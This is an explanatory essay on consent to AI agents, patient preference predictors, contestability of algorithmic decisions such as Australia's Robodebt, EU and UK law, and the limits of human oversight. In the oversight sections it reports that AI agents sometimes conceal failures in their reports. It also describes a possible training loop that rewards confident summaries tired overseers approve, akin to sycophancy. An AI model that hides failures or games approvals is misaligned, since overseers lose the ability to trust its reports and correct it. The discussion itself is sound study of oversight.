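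### How often an agent should ask

If Nadia has to approve every step, she keeps formal control but soon runs into consent fatigue. Suppose the booking takes 30 steps, two of them important, and she has the patience to read only five requests properly. If she can't tell beforehand which ones matter, she has a one in six chance of reading any given important request. She approves the other 25 requests without examining them, much as the bank officer does.

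She could instead give standing permission that expires on Friday and covers one trip, on set dates, for at most $1,000. This caps her losses and suits repeated purchases, but it restricts only what she thought to restrict. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system may push whatever its user left out to an extreme. For example, the agent might book the cheapest flight even if it leaves at four in the morning and involves two changes.

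Broad permission can also cover things a person would refuse if asked about each one. Solove describes how Netflix persuaded Congress to let people agree once to share the title of every video they watched over the next two years. Before that, the law required consent for each disclosure. The legal scholar William McGeveran argued that people would share more than they expected because, without being asked about each video, they wouldn't stop to think about it.

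A third scheme sorts actions by risk. The agent searches freely, reports cheap and reversible actions afterward, and asks before doing anything expensive, irreversible or revealing. This is similar to Solove's duty to match the method of consent to the risk. If the system flags four in five important steps and Nadia reads every flag, her chance of examining an important step is 80 percent instead of 17 percent. But she never gets to review the steps it misses, and whoever defines the categories has considerable real authority. For example, a company that earns commission on travel insurance could classify buying it as routine.

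For most tasks, it is probably best to set standing limits on money, time and data, and to have the agent ask before any irreversible step. Nadia would then have had to answer one question about the tickets, whether to give up refunds or raise her budget by $150. The agent would not have shared her data with partners, because the booking did not require it.

### When the person cannot decide

Sometimes a person cannot say what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The usual standard in such cases is substituted judgment, under which a surrogate, often a relative, tries to decide as the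 patient would have.

Surrogates are often wrong about what patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68 percent of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand were not significantly more accurate.

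Even that figure can flatter surrogates, because some choices are easy to guess. In a study of stroke treatment, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Surrogates were right 96 percent of the time, but simply assuming that everyone wanted the drug would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Of the five patients who would have refused it, surrogates identified one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

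*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

A score of 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. This was the highest score in the study's four scenarios.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting patients' wishes from surveys of people similar to them in characteristics such as age and religion. Critics objected that a decision about a patient should reflect her own values, not those of other women her age. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised predictor, a language model further trained on material such as the patient's emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. It would estimate which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be.

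Nobody had yet completed and formally tested that system when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They cite a similar prototype, built with somewhat different methods, whose predictions were correct up to 70.6 percent of the time. This is close to the 68 percent for surrogates, but the two figures come from different people and questions, so they can't show whether the prototype or surrogates are more accurate. A predictor of similar accuracy could still help a patient who has no family.

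Consent is something a person does, so even a perfectly accurate prediction that someone would agree is not permission. If a neighbour correctly predicts that you would lend him your car and takes it without asking, you have not given him permission. The same distinction matters for systems that predict votes. There may also be no settled preference to predict, since some people find out what they want only when they face the decision.

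*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment: what the patient would have decided, and the claim that others should act on that decision. A predictor can provide evidence of the patient's likely decision, but it takes a moral argument to show that others should follow it.

Defenders can reply that S cannot consent no matter who decides. Her husband's guess is not her choice either, so the objection gives no reason to prefer it to a more accurate prediction. This is a good reply if accuracy is all that matters, but a surrogate can also question the doctors, notice when a prediction rests on an old or insincere post, and answer for the decision. Some patients want a relative to do this even if the relative may guess wrong. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that about 22 percent still put family involvement first after learning how often surrogates don't know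 a patient's wishes.

Surrogates seem open to using patient preference predictors. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using them, though many of those interviewed wanted surrogates to control how they were used. Some feared that hospitals or insurers would use them to deny expensive care. That is a problem of loyalty, and it is especially serious because the patient cannot notice a biased prediction or revoke anyone's authority. Training a model on the patient's emails without her agreement would also be a problem of consent. Her relatives might agree for her, but Earp and colleagues take no position on whether that is enough.

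Both problems are easier to handle while the person can still decide. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested using the predictor to draft an advance directive, a record of a person's wishes about future treatment, which the person could then correct and approve. Their approval would turn the prediction into their own choice, provided they had read the draft.

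## Algorithmic decisions about people and the power to challenge them

Nadia's booking agent and a patient's surrogate are both supposed to serve the person they decide for. Nobody at the bank has that duty to the baker who applied for a loan, so her control depends on contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed.

### Algocracy, domination and the duty to explain

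In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the information used to make decisions, and so limit what people can do within that system. Officials may still hold formal authority. Danaher argues that a public procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder, even when it improves the results.

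Danaher assumes that good results are not enough to justify a procedure. If they were, he points out, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. He builds on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by the wise. Experts might govern better than everyone else, Estlund argues, but people can reasonably reject their authority if they cannot follow the reasons behind it.

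Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf. Workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything until an algorithm plots their route. Danaher fears that public agencies will end up in the same position. If a tax agency uses software to choose whom to audit, people need to be able to examine and criticise the factors it relies on, not just be told that it picks out likely evaders.

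Governments could insist on simpler systems, but Danaher thinks this would be very hard in practice. Companies and agencies guard their methods, machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote, and each new program is built on many others. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes a different step of the argument. It argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties towards them. That seems right. The baker loses little by not knowing how the bank's spam filter works, but if she doesn't know why the bank refused her loan, she can't correct a mistake in her file.

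In Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, even a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Pettit calls this domination. A government avoids dominating people only if they share control over how it uses its power, partly by being able to contest its decisions. Pettit treats domination as a relation between agents, so if a ministry used software to decide benefit claims, the ministry, not the software, would be the one dominating a claimant. A claimant who understood the software perfectly but could do nothing about its results would still be dominated.

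Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that a power takes away little freedom if its holder is very unlikely to use it, so they would have less reason to worry about a well-run ministry. Pettit answers that claimants would then depend on the ministry's continuing goodwill, which the next minister may not share.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that control requires explanation. Those who govern through algorithms must follow proper procedures and have the authority to do what they do. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to check that they meet these requirements, which is impossible unless the people in power can explain how they decide. Lazar therefore holds that some duties of explanation are owed to the public as well as to the person affected. The duty to the public matters because one claimant may see nothing wrong with a letter when a lawyer who has read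 fifty of them would spot the fault.

### The case for a human decision

One way to protect people is to require that a human make the decision. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality, and the EU has had a broader rule since 1995.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) takes the best example in favour of such a right from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Such an official can consider facts that the system has no field for and recognise when a rule makes no sense in an unusual case, and she has to answer for what she does. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that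 decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They reject the argument that because human judgment is so flawed, machines must be an improvement.

### Huq's case against it

Huq considers four justifications for the right and rejects each as a general basis for it.

- **Accuracy.** Machines can predict some things better than people. Flint, Michigan, had a very effective tool for finding dangerous water pipes, gave it up under community pressure, and then found far fewer of them.
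- **Participation and reasons.** A hearing before a hurried official who dislikes the claimant can be more humiliating than a machine's decision. Huq accepts that human review helped Taylor, but asks whether a right to it would make the whole system better over time. People may also hope for mercy, but mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it.
- **Individual treatment.** Officials also rely on generalisations about groups, and a machine can use facts about the individual.
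- **Wider effects.** Machines may give the state more power over its citizens, but scattered individuals, each using a separate right, are unlikely to take that power back.

Huq also doubts that a purely machine decision exists, since people choose the data, the design and the target. A right to a human decision is therefore mostly a right to have a human involved after the machine has produced its result. That involvement can mean little in practice. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to recommend rulings on unemployment claims, to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign each ruling. If she disagreed with the AI, she would have to revise the document, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. Every claimant would formally get a human decision, but the referee would find it much easier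 to agree with the AI than to disagree.

Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that avoids flawed training data, meets industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. Machines would not make decisions that involve moral judgment or for which there is no good measure to predict. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese describes the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

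However, this kind of quality is a property of the whole system. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if events it rates at 10 percent happen 10 percent of the time. If ten of 100 loan applicants will default, a model that assigns each a 10 percent risk is perfectly calibrated, even though it does not distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones. Huq's standard is broader than calibration, but the baker still could not tell from her own refusal whether the bank had met it. She would need an auditor to check the system and some way to correct her own case.

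### Are officials any better?

Huq's most effective argument is that human minds are black boxes too. Nobody can inspect how a judge decided on a sentence, and her stated reasons may not be the real ones. Danaher cites a sharper version from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who suggests that members of a privileged majority may prefer human decision-makers because they can count on human bias to favour them.

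This shows that it is wrong to say people are transparent and machines are not. Machines are easier to examine in one respect, because an investigator can change one fact in the baker's file, run the program again and see whether the answer changes. The same test doesn't work on a loan officer, who will remember the first application.

A faulty formula can do more harm than a biased officer because it makes the same mistake in every branch. The officer's bias affects only her own caseload, and an applicant may do better with the colleague at the next desk. The ability to rerun a program helps an applicant only if somebody runs the test for her or gives her access. Human bias is therefore a good reason to use a program only when people can test it.

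### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, shows that a simple system can do great harm. It used no machine learning. To recover overpaid benefits, the government compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with the income employers had reported to the tax office. Centrelink's figures were fortnightly because entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a year, so the system divided them evenly across fortnights.

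Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then spends 13 fortnights unemployed and on benefits. She reports correctly that she earned nothing while unemployed. The system calculates

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

and concludes that she hid A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits. To see what this costs her, suppose for simplicity that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100.

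| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Correct benefit | None | A$500 |
| Benefit based on averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |

The false debt is 13 × (A$500 − A$50), or A$5,850. The tax office's total and everything she had reported were correct. The error was assuming that she earned money at a steady rate. Peter Whiteford notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this assumption was especially unlikely to hold for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

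### How the burden of proof moved

A government that claims a debt would normally have to prove it. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment approving a first settlement with recipients, describes how Robodebt reversed this:

1. The system found a mismatch and automatically sent the person a letter, telling her to confirm or update her income by a set date.
2. If she did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system treated the averaged figures as her real income.
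3. It calculated a debt and sent her a demand for payment.
4. If she did not pay, the government could pursue her through private debt collectors.

Someone challenging a debt under Australia's Robodebt scheme might need payslips from a café that had closed years before, because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department running the scheme had the power to obtain such documents itself. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so people could not judge whether the debts were wrong.

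Failing to reply is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who don't. There was little reason to believe this, since someone might not reply because she had moved house, was ill, or had thrown away her payslips. The lawyer Joel Townsend said in the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* that many disadvantaged people will be unable to disprove a government claim, which makes their disadvantage worse.

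The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It collected A$751 million, some of it taken from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts. Some people who objected to the first settlement told the court they had considered suicide, and one mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt he did not owe.

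### Why winning an appeal didn't stop the scheme

People could appeal, and by the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. A successful appeal could clear that person's debt, but the system kept sending letters to other people. In November 2019, with a test case before the Federal Court, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that the debt in that case was invalid.

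The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a powerful public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement issued with the report, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

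In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. New evidence from the commission's inquiry later led to a further claim for misfeasance in public office, which means deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, replaced the earlier A$112 million settlement with one providing A$475 million in compensation. According to Beach, the government had kept the scheme going despite legal advice that it could not lawfully base debts on averaging.

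Lazar's argument fits this case better than Danaher's worry about incomprehensible algorithms, since anyone can follow a division by 26. If the department had published its method and the legal basis for it, lawyers could have challenged both before the first letter went out. But critics had publicly explained what was wrong by the end of 2016, and the scheme still ran for almost three more years. Understanding the scheme did not help people who had no way to make the government stop, which is the problem Pettit describes.

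A human decision-maker might not have helped either. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun says the commission's message was that there should have been a "human in the loop". That would have helped only if the official could ask the employer for payslips or refuse to average. An official ordered to apply the same formula would have produced the same A$5,850.

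The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of how any automated process works, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommends a body with power to audit automated decisions, and publication of important tribunal rulings on social security. Under another recommendation, officials would stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless they have express legal authority to continue. A right of appeal is worth much less to someone who has to pay first and can't afford the rent.

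Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals need a right to challenge decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. Robodebt supports both points. The tribunal cases support Huq's doubts about what scattered individuals can achieve, but the test case and the class action were also challenges by individuals, and they got results because a court's decision could affect everybody. Carney finds in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since the inquiry protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

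### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Having officials involved did little to protect parents in the Dutch childcare benefit system. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It ordered many of them to repay all the benefit they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to select applications for checking. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model used foreign nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials who checked high-risk applications received no explanation of the scores.

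Until 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments that were harming these parents, so a right of appeal could not help them much. In Australia, by contrast, the tribunal kept ruling against averaging, but the Australian government ignored it. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Bill Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician in Australia, pointed to the contrast when he complained that no minister had lost a job over Robodebt.

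### What the law lets people demand

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

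The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap. As Huq notes, official guidance puts a decision outside the article if a human meaningfully reviews it, but the GDPR does not say how to judge the quality of that review. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed at every purpose it was meant to serve, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He proposes that people shape systems before they operate, contest their results afterwards and supervise them from above, instead of relying on a person within the decision process.

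In a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan applicant could therefore have rights against the agency that scored her, even if a bank officer signed the refusal.

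A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a phone company in Austria that refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of how the check had actually used their personal data to reach its result. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but a mathematical formula or a description of every step would not. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

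Lawmakers have been giving organisations more freedom to automate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that a company can treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The UK has already relaxed its version, and since February 2026 organisations there may automate most significant decisions if they offer safeguards. The stricter limits now apply mainly to sensitive data such as health records.

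The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in lending, hiring and public benefits, and it applies even when a person makes the final decision. The right was due to take effect in August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that define those systems, to December 2027 at the latest, and people probably could not rely on Article 86 until those rules apply.

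California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated technology in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, lending and healthcare. Businesses already using such technology must comply from January 1, 2027.

| Law | What a person can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to give her side, and a way to contest the decision | Meaningful human review takes a decision outside the article |
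| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation of how an automated decision used her data | A regulator or court may let a company withhold trade secrets |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Gives no right to have the decision changed |
| UK rules | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention, and a way to contest it | Applies only if no human was meaningfully involved |
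| California rules | Notice beforehand, an explanation on request, and a chance to opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human | Covers larger businesses but not government agencies |

None of these laws would have fully addressed Robodebt. California's rules do not cover governments. The AI Act probably would not apply, because it excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A law aimed only at advanced AI would therefore miss one of the worst known cases of automated government decisions. The GDPR uses a broader term, "automated processing", which covers simple arithmetic, but it allows legislation to authorise automated decisions if the legislation includes suitable safeguards.

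The explanations are also limited to the information the system had. The baker might learn that the bank would have approved her loan if her account balance had been €4,000 higher. She cannot learn from such an explanation whether her contract to supply two schools would have made a difference, because the system never had that information. To get the contract considered, she has to reach a person who can take new evidence into account and has the power to change the result.

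## What a human reviewer needs in order to decide

Many organisations say they have the kind of reviewer the baker needs. Suppose Ines is one such reviewer, handling benefit claims at a public agency. Software recommends approving or refusing each claim, and nothing takes effect until she signs. To decide claims rather than just sign them, she needs enough expertise to recognise a bad recommendation and a judgment of her own to compare it with. She also needs time and information to look into the case, and the power to reject the recommendation.

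### Seventy-two seconds a case

Ines receives 400 cases in an eight-hour day. That gives her

8 × 3,600 / 400 = 72 seconds

for each, without a break. Suppose a proper review takes 12 minutes, because she has to read the claimant's letter and check a fact with an employer. She could do 40 of these a day if she ignored the other 360 cases. But she has to sign those too, and a glance and a signature take about 20 seconds. The number of proper reviews, *x*, therefore has to satisfy

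720*x* + 20(400 − *x*) = 28,800,

which gives about 30, or 7 percent of her cases. If the software makes 20 mistakes a day and she chooses cases at random, she will properly examine one or two of those mistakes.

Reviewing every case properly would take ten people. It would be cheaper to have the software flag doubtful cases. If the 30 cases the reviewer checks then include half of the mistakes, she examines ten mistakes a day instead of one or two. She still signs the other ten, which are likely to be cases where the software was wrong but indicated no uncertainty.

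More time would not help a reviewer whose screen showed only a score. People who supervise AI agents often have too much information instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a stream of plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages that arrives faster than anyone can review it. A user could read the agent's own summary, but agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports.

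### Having a view of one's own

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that researchers had documented the bias in fields such as aviation long before language models. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own, and Ines always sees the recommendation first.

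Reviewers can make an effort and still miss an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw AI agents whose code contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. An official who rechecked the arithmetic in a Robodebt case would likewise have missed the error.

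### The ironies of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation" in industrial control. Designers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operators mostly watch, so they are out of practice when something unusual happens and they have to take over.

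Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may also have no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right.

Bainbridge also noticed that the people monitoring automated plants at the time had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would not have that experience. Similarly, Ines may have decided claims herself for ten years before the software arrived, but her successor will have learned the job from the software's recommendations.

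### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

In a survey of US health workers reported by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Direct evidence of skill loss is limited and mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly showed clinicians losing skills.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that began using software to highlight possible polyps during some colonoscopies. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

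A later trial in Norway found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Compared past records from before and after AI arrived | Followed the same doctors through three phases |
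| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies in the main analysis | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, including 1,739 with AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection without AI, before exposure | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |

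The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

Something other than AI may explain the Polish result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload could be responsible. The mix of patients also changed, although the decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which could partly be chance.

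In the second period of the Polish study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the original 28.4 percent without it. The doctors may have become less careful even when the software was running. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have missed more of them.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a smaller loss. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall in detection from 28.3 percent to about 23. Also, when the researchers measured unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. That difference could matter, because people may pay less attention when they are used to having help nearby, then recover once it has gone.

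### Students who never learn the skill

The doctors in Poland already knew how to find polyps, but students who rely on AI may not acquire a skill at all. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used 3.2 million learning records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and manipulate a graph on the screen.

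Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. The drop was 31.3 percent among high school students and 9 percent among middle school students, with no clear change among fifth graders. In a separate set of college placement tests, response times on the two kinds of problem diverged only when nobody supervised the test, so it is unlikely that students had simply become faster at word problems.

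Rismanchian and colleagues examined whether students were learning less by analysing 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. For a student who would otherwise have a 60 percent chance of answering correctly, that chance would fall to about 53 percent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent, presumably because students could ask a chatbot during the test.

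A change in the curriculum can't easily explain the opposite results in the two settings. But nobody observed who used AI, and the study times and test answers came from different groups of students, so the data can't show that the students who used AI were the ones who learned less. The estimated learning loss is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 2 to 44 percent. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there.

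A randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gives better evidence of cause and effect. They let some of about 1,000 high school students use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Students with unrestricted access did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. AI can therefore help people practise without doing for them the part they need to learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues even reported better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, though they studied only six doctors.

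### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill matters only if someone needs it to judge the system's work or to take over. Few accountants can still do long division quickly, and their clients are no worse off, because anyone can check one calculator against another.

By this standard, a doctor's unaided detection rate matters less if the software is always on. But she still has to steer the camera, since the software can only highlight what the camera shows, and decide whether a highlighted spot needs removing. Similarly, Ines can safely forget how to calculate a benefit by hand, but she must be able to tell when the standard calculation doesn't fit someone's circumstances.

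An organisation may not need everyone to keep the skill of deciding cases without the software. A few officials who regularly do so could check its results and train others. But the organisation would have to choose them before the skill disappeared, and pay for work that looks unnecessary while the software performs well.

### Do agents wear out their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents weaken the abilities people need to use them safely. A user who must approve step after step develops approval fatigue, much like the consent fatigue that privacy notices cause. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice and loses track of what it is doing.

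Training could then make the problem worse. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because its summary is short and confident. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will reward short, confident summaries, which make it easier for the next user to approve a bad plan. Training on people's preferences can produce sycophancy in much the same way.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives users pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise while it is still working. They agree that better explanations would help, but note that people rarely read them closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead. They also argue that nobody has yet shown that better-aligned agents will need no supervision, and that approvals from tired users are a poor guide for training such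 agents.

Their position paper describes the training loop as a possibility, not something they have observed. The evidence for its parts is uneven. Approval fatigue is easy to believe, given how many requests agents make, but the Norwegian trial gives some reason to doubt that AI use always erodes expertise. A developer could also break the loop by checking approved plans independently before training on them. And if agents make far fewer mistakes, users could be safer overall even if they supervise less well. The argument is most convincing for rare failures that are damaging or irreversible, because someone still needs to be able to stop those even when the average error rate is low.

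### Responsibility without control

Ines has the formal power to refuse a recommendation, but suppose each refusal requires a written justification that takes ten minutes. At 72 seconds a case, she could finish about eight other cases in that time. If her manager judges her by how many cases she finishes, she has a strong reason to agree with the software. The Nevada plan for unemployment claims would have added an investigation each time a referee disagreed.

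If a claimant later loses her home because of a wrong refusal, Ines's signature is on the file. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator, who may have had little control, takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

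In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed her distraction, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep drivers from becoming complacent. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bears some blame because she could have watched the road and braked, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that, as Bainbridge had warned, people do badly.

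In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies give agencies an excuse to use flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a human reviewer makes the final decision.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas Robodebt put it on the people who received its letters. An agency could still rely on conscientious officials like the one who discovered the error in Catherine Taylor's file, but it would first have to test whether their working conditions allowed them to find errors.

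### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems, including many used in lending and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
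- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

At least two competent people must confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

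These provisions cover expertise, information and the power to refuse, but neither sets a minimum review time. Ines's agency could claim to comply while giving her 72 seconds a case, though a court might decide that this was not effective oversight or adequate support.

Article 14 protects independent judgment only weakly. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, and that it puts this duty on the provider. But automation bias also has organisational causes, which the provider doesn't control. A provider could put a warning in the manual while the agency doubled Ines's caseload. Warnings also had little effect in Mor Naaman's experiments on biased writing suggestions.

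Enforcement will also be difficult, because to prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need some idea of what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. Ines's agency would probably pass a checklist, since it has a trained reviewer and a button for refusing.

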